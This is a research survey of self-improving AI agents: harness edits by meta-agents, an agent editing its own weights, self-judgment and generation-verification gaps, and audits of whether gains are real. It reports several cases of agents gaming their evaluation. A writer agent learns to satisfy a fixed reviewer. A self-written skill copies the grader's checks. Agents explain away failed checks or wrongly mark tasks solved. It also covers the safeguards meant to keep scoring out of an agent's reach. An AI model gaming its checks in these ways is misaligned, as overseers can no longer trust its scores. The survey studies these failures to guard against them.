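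On TerminalBench-2, each model made different edits to its own harness. MiniMax M2.5 added instructions to create a first version of the required file early and to change its approach after 50 tool calls. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B added a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged. GLM-5 added an instruction to make newly installed tools available in later command-line sessions. In AppWorld, all three models learned to read every page of a list before acting. With the initial harness, for example, MiniMax M2.5 had requested money from all seven people in a group, including four who had already paid.

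These results also count against Shah and Kathrotia's view that a small task agent requires an external optimizer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, yet its edits to its own harness more than doubled its score on all three benchmarks. It had considerable help, though, because the evaluation system had already sorted the failures. No model edited another's harness, so the experiment doesn't show that each model was its own best editor.

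### A separate debugger and written predictions

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 in three roles on TerminalBench-2. The task agent started with only a command-line tool. A debugger read several runs of each task and reported why they succeeded or failed. The meta-agent read these reports, which it could check against the original traces, and could edit any part of the harness.

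For each edit, the meta-agent had to list the tasks it expected to fix and the ones it might break. The system compared these lists with the next round's results and reversed edits that had failed. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's human-designed Codex harness. The final score was measured on the same 89 tasks used to guide the edits, and later audits raised doubts about how much of the gain is real. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search hadn't used, the new harness scored 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks. The new harness also used 12% fewer tokens there.

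Jiahang Lin and colleagues then put parts of the final harness into the starting one, one at a time. Memory raised the score by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3 and middleware by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. GPT-5.4 was evidently weaker at writing general instructions for itself, although the memory that helped most was also text, consisting of 12 lessons about specific kinds of mistakes.

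It is unclear whether the meta-agent's work needs to be divided among several roles. *HarnessX* (2026) compares a four-stage meta-agent with a single agent running on the same model. The task agent scored 87.4% with the four-stage version and 86.4% with the single agent, a difference of about one task out of 103. The four-stage version used around 12% fewer tokens, so dividing the work saved some money but did not clearly improve the edits.

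### An agent that edits its own weights

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that edits its model's weights rather than its harness. The agent runs on Qwen3.5-27B and does household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation. It edits the weights between work sessions, without conventional training or help from another model. The same model still does the work, diagnoses the failures and writes the change.

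In its one successful editing session, the agent found that 1,366 of its 4,418 practice steps had ended without an action. Each time, it had reasoned until it hit the limit of 512 tokens. It compared the network's internal activity during short and overlong replies and took the difference as a direction, u. After some failed edits, it changed one weight matrix, W:

W ← W + 10uuᵀW

With u scaled to length 1, this multiplies the part of the layer's output along u by 11 and leaves the rest unchanged. An earlier edit to the same layer had the opposite sign and seemed to make replies longer, so the agent reversed the sign. It then tested several strengths and asked for a final check on 256 reserved practice tasks, where the share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points.

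Fan and colleagues ran the edited and unchanged agents on the same held-out tasks, with 48 random seeds per task. Completion rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2). Wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%. In rooms that hadn't appeared in practice, completion rose from 37.8% to 42.2%. This is unusually clean evidence that an agent improved itself, because the held-out tasks weren't used to find or accept the edit and the researchers chose the main measures in advance.

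The gain was small, and the agent kept an edit in only one of four sessions. Smaller models from the same family kept none. The 4B model made itself worse in 14 of 15 tests and withdrew its edit, the 9B model never requested a test, and the 2B model did too poorly on the tasks to begin. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears with scale, but the evidence for a threshold is weak because the 4B and 9B models had only one session each, and the 27B model also failed in its first.

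The comparison also doesn't show whether another model would have found a better edit, or whether telling the agent to keep its replies short would have worked just as well. In *HarnessX*, a harness that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B raised the smaller model's ALFWorld score from 53.0% to 97.0%. The two setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the *HarnessX* result shows that harness edits can raise scores substantially on this benchmark.

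### The case for model empathy

Gu argues that using one model in both roles is an advantage because of what he calls "model empathy" in the announcement reproduced by Xpod. He says that when the task agent loses direction at step 14, a meta-agent recognizes the failure because it has the same weights. It also writes a harness that the task agent's model will understand. Gu's evidence is that a Claude meta-agent got better results with a Claude task agent than with a GPT one, but he gives no scores.

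This comparison changes the wrong agent. The Claude pair could have won because Claude was better at the tasks, whoever wrote the harness. A proper test needs all four pairings. If S(m, t) is the final score with model m as the meta-agent and model t as the task agent, the advantage of matching them is

[S(Claude, Claude) + S(GPT, GPT) − S(Claude, GPT) − S(GPT, Claude)] / 2

Each model appears once in each role in both the matched and the mixed pairs, so differences in overall strength cancel out. Suppose the Claude meta-agent brings the Claude task agent to 80% and the GPT task agent to 70%, while the GPT meta-agent brings them to 79% and 69%. Gu would still see the Claude pair beat the pair with a Claude meta-agent and a GPT task agent by ten points, but the advantage of matching would be zero.

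*HarnessX* tested one meta-agent across model families by having Claude Opus 4.6 write harnesses for three task agents on ALFWorld. The score rose by 11.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20.9 for GPT-5.4 and 44.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. The Claude agent started highest and had the least room to improve, but the edits also removed a smaller share of its failures, 68% compared with 90% for GPT-5.4 and 94% for Qwen. Any advantage Opus may have from sharing a model family with the task agent was too small to appear in these results.

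Harnesses that a model writes for itself often help other models too. The one GPT-5.4 wrote in *Agentic Harness Engineering* raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 10.1 points and GPT-5.4's own by 7.3. Two other models, from Alibaba and Google, gained 6.3 and 5.1 points. At two other reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points, perhaps because the search fitted the harness's time and step limits to one setting. In *HarnessCompass*, a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%. *AutoSaddler*'s harness, which Opus 4.6 wrote while also acting as the task agent, raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6%.

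None of these transfer tests included a harness that the receiving model had written for itself, which might have worked even better. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark and finds that the best harness depends on both the model and the task. The advantage of using the model developer's own harness also varies by setting. A good harness may therefore need to suit its model, but that doesn't mean the same model has to write it.

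### Checking the full pairing tables

The appendix of *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* contains the pairings that Gu's comparison lacks. Three models each served as the task agent with seven meta-agents, one of which was the same model. The table compares each model's score after its own edits with its average score after the other six models' edits.

| Benchmark | Task agent | Start | Own edits | Other models' edits, average | Best meta-agent |
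|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 76.4% | 76.5% | Haiku 4.5, 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 75.6% | 75.2% | Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, 76.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 40.0% | 38.1% | Itself, 40.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Opus 4.6 | 61.0% | 64.4% | 63.3% | Sonnet 4.6, 64.6% |
| MCP-Atlas | Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.6% | Haiku 4.5, 58.2% |
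| MCP-Atlas | Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 24.3% | 26.3% | Opus 4.6, 29.3% |
| SkillsBench | Opus 4.6 | 25.6% | 30.2% | 30.0% | Three models tied, 31.4% |
| SkillsBench | Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.2% | Qwen3.5-9B, 31.4% |
| SkillsBench | Qwen3-235B | 4.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | Qwen3.5-9B, 8.1% |

A model was its own best editor in one case out of nine, about what we would expect if matching made no difference. On average, a model scored 0.3 points higher with its own edits than with other models' edits. Some meta-agents may be better than others, so a fairer comparison uses only the three models that appear in both roles and applies the matching formula to all nine of their pairings. The advantage is again 0.3 points on average, with about +0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, −0.5 on MCP-Atlas and +1 on SkillsBench. Differences this small are well within the noise of single runs.

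Matching by family does slightly better. The same kind of calculation for Claude and Qwen models gives an advantage of about one point, but most of it comes from SkillsBench, the smallest of the three benchmarks. A small effect is therefore still possible. A large one should have been visible, because most of the edits were written instructions, where a shared way of reading and writing should help most.

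### Does a model know what it will do?

Model empathy assumes that a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, GPT-5.4 had to predict in writing how its edits would change the results of another copy of itself, which tests part of this assumption.

It was fairly good at predicting which tasks its edits would fix. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% went from failing to passing, and these made up 51.4% of all the tasks that did so. Random lists would have scored 6.5% and 10.6%. It was much worse at predicting which tasks its edits would break. Only 11.8% of the tasks it flagged as at risk broke, and these made up 11.1% of all the tasks that broke. Random lists would have scored 5.6% and 5.4%.

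The meta-agent may predict repairs better than damage because it designs each edit to fix particular failures, so it already knows where to expect improvement, while damage can appear anywhere else. Its success with repairs could also come from the debugger's detailed reports, which any capable model could use. Showing that GPT-5.4 has special knowledge of itself would require a comparison in which another model read the same reports and edits and made worse predictions. Jiahang Lin and colleagues did not run that comparison.

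The weight-editing agent doesn't provide clear evidence of self-knowledge either. It found the right place and direction for its edit by reading recorded activity, trying changes and measuring the results. Another model with the same access could have followed the same procedure. So an agent that can run good experiments can improve itself without special insight into its own behavior.

### Shared blind spots

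Sharing a model may help the meta-agent understand the task agent, but it may also lead both to make the same mistakes. In the invoice example, a second copy of the model might misread the dates in the trace just as the first did, while a model with different tendencies might catch the error. A fresh context wouldn't help if the misreading comes from the model's weights.

An outside grader can limit the damage. If eight date questions fail against the correct answers, the meta-agent has a reason to look again even if nothing in the trace seems wrong. *Self-Harness* describes a model correcting its own tendency with this kind of help. On a task to build a graphics program, GLM-5 first explained away several failed checks and finished anyway. After its own edits, it repaired the failed check before finishing. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that many of the remaining failures happen at the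 end of a task, when an agent takes its own check as proof that it has succeeded. Without a grader, a meta-agent running on the same model might well accept that check as proof too.

GPT-5.4's difficulty in predicting damage could be a blind spot, but another model might have missed the same tasks. Qwen3-235B's results on MCP-Atlas are also ambiguous. Its own edits lowered its score by 0.7 points, while Opus 4.6's edits raised it by 4.3. But Qwen3-235B was the weakest meta-agent for that benchmark overall, so it may have been poor at this kind of editing in general rather than at finding its own faults in particular.

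Empathy and blind spots would push the scores in opposite directions, so the near-zero advantage in the pairing tables could mean that both effects are small or that they roughly cancel out. Researchers could test this by giving two models the same failed traces, half from each model, and counting how often each finds the true cause. If blind spots matter, a model should do worse on its own recurring errors than on the other model's. For now, a builder has little reason to prefer or avoid a matched pair, so it makes sense to start with whichever model is cheaper or easier to run in both roles and bring in a different one for failures that keep returning after several edits.

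## Whether an agent can judge its own work well enough to improve it

Every self-improvement loop needs a signal that shows which version of the agent is better. Most of the loops described so far get it from outside the agent, through unit tests, answer keys or human grades. Many jobs have no such outside signal. For example, a company might have 5,000 questions about its invoices but no verified answers.

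The agent would then have to supply the signal itself, and Ren and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A model can score an answer against a rubric, choose between two answers or write a critique. It can also answer the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of correctness. But agreement is misleading when the agent keeps making the same mistake. If 03/04 means 3 April and the agent reads it as 4 March in nine attempts out of ten, it will choose the wrong total by majority vote.

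### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from its own judgment. A model f writes many answers to each question. A second model g, which may be the same one, scores them, and a filter removes the low scorers. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting rise in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

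J(f) is the average true quality of f's answers, and û_g is g's score for an answer. The function w turns scores into weights, for example 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so f[w(û_g)] is f's output after filtering. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate J, but they never give those answers to the models.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right four times, so J(f) is 40%. The table shows the result of filtering its answers with three hypothetical judges.

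| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right after filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 3/5 = 60% | +20 points |
| 2 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 2/5 = 40% | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 1/4 = 25% | −15 points |

The second judge rejects half of the answers, but it rejects right and wrong ones at the same rate, so filtering doesn't raise the share of right answers. Writing 1,000 answers instead of ten wouldn't help. The same is true of edits to a harness. If half of an agent's edits add four points and the other half subtract four, and the agent can't tell which are which, it gains nothing on average, however many it proposes.

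Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of many sizes. In math, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every method of checking their own answers. For larger models using a suitable method, the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with the computation used in training. In trivia, where a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either, none of the four Qwen models tested gained even one point, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly.

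Self-checking should work well on small sudoku puzzles, because a finished grid is much easier to check than to produce. Filtering raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model from 8.8% to 25.8%. Three smaller models from the same family gained essentially nothing, so even an easy check takes some ability.

The gap also widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot. A model therefore doesn't automatically become a better judge of its own work as it improves, because that work also becomes harder to judge.

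Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When Song and colleagues trained models on their own filtered answers to math problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models wrongly filtered out rare correct ones. Part of the first round's rise in accuracy came from following the required answer format, an effect that also complicated the hyperagent results. These were 2024 models answering short questions, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents, but self-improvement still requires a judge that does better than chance.

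### Revising an answer without outside feedback

An agent can also write one answer and then look for mistakes in it. Doing this without outside tests, tools or hints is called *intrinsic self-correction*. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that language models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after trying. This was a serious problem for early self-improvement methods, which assumed that a model could reliably judge its own output (*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, 2026).

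A little arithmetic shows how revision can do harm. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ab

Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right ones to wrong ones. It gains nine percentage points if it starts at 60% accuracy, but loses one and a half if it starts at 90%. Stronger models may also correct a smaller share of their errors than weaker ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li that found this pattern, and in which the stronger models' errors were deeper.

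Newer results are less discouraging than the 2023 ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 start with high accuracy and still improve through repeated revision, with diminishing returns. However, some of the methods it tests search the web, so this isn't purely evidence about self-judgment. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision without outside feedback raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning on a causal reasoning test from 74.0% to 78.3%, so an extra check can help even a model that has already reasoned through its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the benefit varies with the task, which fits the contrast between trivia and sudoku.

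Models overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and measures it by presenting the same error as the model's own and as someone else's. The blind spot rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training. Models corrected more of their own mistakes when a word such as "But" or "However" was added after the error, so they were able to correct errors they had been overlooking. Reasoning models routinely produce such words, which may be one reason they revise better.

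*Cross-Context Review* recommends having the model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like someone else's, but it did not measure whether this removes the blind spot. If a new session does remove it, that is another reason to give a meta-agent a fresh context.

Outside information still helps an agent far more than reviewing its own work again. *Seq@K* (2026) cites RefineBench, a 2025 benchmark on which self-refinement added little while targeted feedback brought leading models close to a perfect score. Those models could evidently fix problems once told what they were, but had trouble finding them on their own. Most of this research concerns single tasks or a few attempts. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* notes that the research doesn't cover agents that grade themselves throughout a long run, where many later edits can build on one bad judgment.

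### Skills written with and without evidence

Two 2026 projects had agents write skills for themselves and got opposite results. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two separate sessions for each task. In the first, an agent read the instructions and explored the task's files, then wrote one or more skills for tasks of that type. It was told not to solve the task itself. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with those skills available. The table compares pass rates with these skills, with no skills, and with skills that people had prepared.

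| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In one of the most extreme cases Li and colleagues examined, an agent had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill wrongly stated that the measurements were in millimeters, so the answer was off by a factor of 1,000, even though every other step was correct. The human-curated skill included a specific warning against that assumption. The agent that wrote the skill had no results to check it against, and the agent that used the skill accepted the units it gave.

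The evidence that the skills didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. In ten of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. An unopened skill should leave the score unchanged, so the audit doesn't fully explain why these two agents lost more than 11 points. *SoK* (2026) cites earlier SkillsBench figures in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. The advantage of human-curated skills may also be somewhat inflated, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Self-written skills can fail to help even when agents load them. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a set of investment tasks, agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model), but accuracy rarely improved.

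In the other project, two MIT Sloan students working with Microsoft studied an agent that handles employee support tickets. They split 104 tickets into 80 for developing skills and 24 for testing. The agent attempted tickets repeatedly, and the students grouped its runs into those from tickets where it succeeded about eight times in ten and those from tickets where it succeeded three to seven times in ten. A model then read the runs and wrote either a workflow skill, a checklist of steps, or an "ontology" skill, which maps people and resources to the actions they allow. Some versions also included worked examples.

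Without a skill, the agent succeeded in 39 of 120 test runs, or 32.5%. The table gives its success rate with each skill.

| Skill | From mostly successful runs | From mixed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 46.7% | 45.8% |
| Workflow with examples | 59.2% | 46.7% |
| Ontology | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Ontology with examples | 41.7% | 34.2% |

The best skill raised success by 26.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.0 to 39.2. This somewhat overstates the gain to expect on new tickets, because the skill was chosen as the best of eight on the test tickets. However, all eight beat the baseline, by an average of 12.4 points. On a ticket about sticking laptop keys, for example, the agent often marked the problem as solved. The skill described the expected form of the answer and included an instruction to stop and put the ticket on hold once the employee had agreed to report back.

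The most important difference between the projects is probably that the support agent learned from real attempts with known outcomes, while the SkillsBench agents had to guess what would go wrong. But knowing which runs had succeeded mattered much more for some skills than for others. Choosing mostly successful runs added 12.5 points to a workflow skill with examples and only 0.9 to one without. A worked example copied from a failed run can repeat the mistake, but a general procedure may still work even if a few of the runs behind it failed. The students also report that unlabeled runs helped least, but give no figures.

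The tasks also differed. Each support skill drew on many tickets from one kind of job and then applied to more tickets of that kind, while a SkillsBench agent had only one unfamiliar task to work from. A proper test would give the same model the same runs with correct labels, shuffled labels or no labels.

Other SkillsBench results suggest that models can write useful skills. In the experiments that paired different models, Opus 4.6 raised its own score by nearly five points by writing skills from graded runs. *Skill^∞*, which revises skills over repeated rounds, did much better with GPT-6 Luna. The agent scored 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills it wrote without this process, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with the revised ones. It reached 55.9% even when the system couldn't improve its own revision method. A model can therefore write instructions as useful as a person's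 if it has a way to find out whether they work.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

When no test exists for an agent's work, a builder can train a reviewer to grade it instead. But an agent that optimizes for a fixed reviewer's scores will tend to find the reviewer's weaknesses. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the reviewer improve along with the agent it grades. The name comes from an evolutionary hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

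The system stores task agents, reviewers and a meta-agent in one editable codebase and searches with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method. It divides the search into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer grades all the task agents' work, so the standard doesn't change.
2. The search meanwhile produces new reviewers and tests them on examples with known labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer takes over only if it beats the current one on a cautious estimate of accuracy.
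4. After a replacement, the system deletes every grade that depended on the old reviewer, because the two sets of grades aren't comparable.

The cautious estimate of a reviewer's accuracy is the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong decisions the reviewer has made. For a reviewer that gets 45 of 50 examples right, the estimate is about 0.80. For one that gets nine of ten right, it is only about 0.64, because luck can more easily produce a high score on so few examples.

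The main coding test used DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, with GPT-6 Astra. The coder's test results still guided the search, and the reviewer added a second opinion on each patch (code change) after reading the task and the patch, but not the tests. The resulting coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the coder from a similar search without an evolving reviewer. Each kind of search was run once. On Polyglot, the lead was three tasks out of 166.

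The reviewer's grades probably don't explain the DeepSWE lead. The six replacement reviewers before the last accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests, so their approval was almost no evidence that a patch worked. The winning coder appeared while one of them was in place. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of passing ones. Iacob and colleagues mention that evolving the two together may have helped in another way. Of the accepted edits to the code, 83% changed parts that the coder and reviewer shared or that served both, so work on the reviewer may have improved the coder directly. Chance could also account for a two-task lead.

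Writing scientific papers is a better test of the idea, because no benchmark can score a new paper automatically. The labels for the reviewer came from past decisions to accept or reject human papers. When Iacob and colleagues kept the reviewer fixed, the search ended with a writer whose 75 validation papers were all accepted, even though that reviewer agreed with the human decisions only 78% of the time. The writer had learned to satisfy the reviewer, so the score could no longer be used to tell better papers from worse ones. When they replaced the reviewer instead, its accuracy rose to between 91% and 95%, although the margins of error were wide.

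Reviewers also tended to be lenient with machine-written work. The best one from the comparison search accepted AI-generated papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To counter this, the system collected the AI papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them:

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

Here p₊ is the share of good human papers accepted, p₋ the share of weak human papers rejected, and r the share of the collected AI papers rejected. The new reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI and human papers, and its accuracy on human papers fell from 84% to 80%. The equal acceptance rates don't show that the reviewer was fair, because the formula rewards it for rejecting an AI paper, even a good one.

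A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new writer's papers and 21.8% of those by the writer from the comparison search, which had a similar cost. One of the reviewers came from the new system, but the new writer still leads 42% to 26% without it. The result shows that the writer could convince reviewers it hadn't trained against, but no human experts read the papers, so it doesn't show that the science was better.

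### What has to stay out of the agent's reach

Even in this system, the agent doesn't control the final standard for its work. The meta-agent can rewrite a reviewer completely, but it can't change the labeled examples, the scoring program or the rule for replacing reviewers. These limits keep the reviewer from drifting far. If every estimate of accuracy is within three points of the reviewer's true score on the labeled examples, a replacement can lower that score by at most six points.

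Iacob and colleagues hold out test tasks and split the tasks used during the search into training and validation sets. The meta-agent can ask for results on the training tasks. Results on the validation tasks determine which versions are kept, but the meta-agent never sees them.

One SkillsBench task shows what can happen without such a barrier. An agent's self-written skill scored 100% on the task, while the human-curated one scored 0%. The agent had worked in the same environment that the grader would later inspect, and its skill listed every page element the grader would check. The skill would have been little use on another task.

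Both scoring and selection need to be protected from the agent, because an agent that controls selection could leave the scores unchanged and still keep a lower-scoring version it prefers. Zhang and colleagues hid the test tasks from their hyperagents, but they warn that an agent can still exploit flaws in the scores that guide its search.

Keeping these parts fixed has drawbacks. A fixed standard preserves its own errors, so an agent rewarded for matching past conference decisions will learn the reviewers' biases along with their good judgment. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may even amplify those biases. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that their labeled examples similarly limit how accurate a reviewer can become. The problem is worse for a harness search without unit tests, which has no such examples to correct its judge.

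An agent can also run out of new things to learn from a fixed set of tasks. Iacob and colleagues tested this on the robot task from the hyperagent experiments, again with a jumping test at the end. Five searches used the same walking task throughout, and five gradually added obstacles. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without. Average scores were 0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without. People designed the obstacles and chose when to add them, so the agent didn't need control over its tasks to benefit from changing ones. There is less evidence that keeping the selection rule fixed does any harm, since hyperagents that could edit theirs did no better than those with a hand-designed one.

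A builder can also use the model's judgment to guide the search without giving it the final decision. In Fu and colleagues' system, a judge model compares the code of two agent versions without seeing any tasks or results. The system combines these comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version i a strength θᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A version with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The resulting ranking helps determine which versions to edit and test next. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while running a version on 50 benchmark tasks costs about $6. A bad judgment can waste part of the search, but benchmark results can still reveal the mistake.

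The company with 5,000 unanswered invoice questions could do something similar after checking 50 of the agent's answers by hand. That sample would be too small to detect a two-point improvement reliably, but it could show whether the agent accepts its right answers much more often than its wrong ones, and so whether its judgment is worth using on the other 4,950.

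## How much of the measured gain is real improvement

Even a loop with a correct answer key can raise its score without making the agent better at its job. In the invoice example, the date tool is evidence of improvement skill because it was a better design. A list of British file names in the prompt would not have been, because it would have helped only on the search set. A higher score that comes from more computation, for example from making the task agent answer every question five times and submit the most common answer, isn't evidence either, because the builder could have done that without a meta-agent.

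Luck can raise the score too. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates how much a loop would appear to gain if none of its edits had any effect. If an unchanged agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, a loop that tries 99 such edits would accept about four and report a gain of about five points. This assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, which is only roughly true when every version faces the same tasks. Testing the winner on new tasks removes the false gain on average. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes another remedy, a stricter rule for accepting edits called *REUSE*, which accounts for the loop's repeated use of the same tasks. Chen and colleagues report that it cut the share of wrongly accepted edits from as much as 20.7% to zero in live experiments.

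### Harness evolution against repeated attempts

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared a self-improvement loop with simply trying each task several times. They used the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In each test, one model filled every role. Each of the four methods started from the same one-tool harness and had five attempts per task:

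- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and submits one of them.
- Sequential refinement makes the attempts in turn, each with a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks, edits one shared harness, and repeats. For this, they used Agentic Harness Engineering without its component for looking up existing harnesses.
- Harness scaling edits a separate harness for each task after every attempt.

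They ran everything twice. They left out the cost of writing the edits, which favors the two methods that edit harnesses. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests | With unit tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
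| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, the model had to judge its own work. Parallel sampling gained about four points, while harness evolution finished slightly below the initial harness. GPT-5.4 did worst, falling from 75.3% to 69.7% after editing its own harness. This fits the earlier evidence that an agent needs an outside signal to tell good edits from bad ones.

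With unit tests, the 12-point gap between harness evolution and parallel sampling is misleading. Harness evolution's 69.7% is the average success rate of a single attempt. Parallel sampling's 82.0% comes from making five attempts and using the tests to find one that passed, which is impossible on a real job without such tests. The last column is a fairer comparison because both methods get credit for a task if any attempt passes. Harness evolution still trails by three points, almost entirely because of GPT-5.4 mini. With Opus 4.6 it scored 83.2% to parallel sampling's 84.8%, and with GPT-5.4 it led 89.3% to 87.1%.

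The more damaging result is that average scores did not improve on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning edits that fit the search tasks and little else. But single-attempt scores had risen by only about two points on the search tasks, so there was little improvement to carry over. The loop may have found few edits that mattered. With 34 test tasks, the test could also have missed a real gain of two or three points.

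### Long games

Wang and colleagues suggest that TerminalBench might leave little room for a better harness because current models already score well on it, a command line is enough for most of the tasks they can solve, and developers may have trained them for it. They therefore tried two sets of long games, starting from harnesses that people had already engineered well.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar visual game. Over 25 games, with at most 2,000 moves in each, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 points with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own memory, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. Both gains are about 80%. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra was stuck on the second of six levels after 1,415 moves when it could edit only its memory. When it could also write code, it wrote a tool that compares symbols after rotating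 and reflecting them, and finished all six levels in 256 moves.

The playing agent rewrote its own harness during the game, with no separate meta-agent, so this is one of the best results so far for a single agent doing both jobs. However, the score depends on the square of an agent's efficiency, which makes improvements look large. The number of levels Opus 4.8 completed rose by less than the score did, from 4.5 to 6.2 per game. The budget also limits moves but not thinking, and Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 132 times per game, so part of the gain may come from more computation per move. The edits lasted from level to level, but nobody tested them on a different game.

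The other set came from EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks. In each of its five games, the agent writes a program to play the game, submits it for scoring and revises it over 12 hours. A separate meta-agent paused the working agent at intervals to edit the working agent's harness. This time counted against the 12 hours, so the budget was stricter. Opus 4.8's average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8, an average gain of 11%. The edited harness did better in seven of the ten combinations of game and model.

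Both the split and unsplit arrangements can therefore beat a fixed harness when tasks are long and unfamiliar and feedback is detailed. The two sets of games differ too much to show which arrangement is better.

### Dividing a gain into three parts

A matched budget shows whether a loop beats repeated attempts, but it doesn't show what the edits did. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain on the search set among the three possible sources. Let S be the score, H₀ the initial harness and Ĥ the evolved one. They build two more versions for comparison. H₀ˢᶜᵃˡᵉ is the initial harness with as much computation as Ĥ uses, and Ĥⁿᵉᵘᵗʳᵃˡ is Ĥ with its detected shortcuts disabled. Then

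T = S(H₀ˢᶜᵃˡᵉ) − S(H₀)

O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥⁿᵉᵘᵗʳᵃˡ)

G = S(Ĥⁿᵉᵘᵗʳᵃˡ) − S(H₀ˢᶜᵃˡᵉ)

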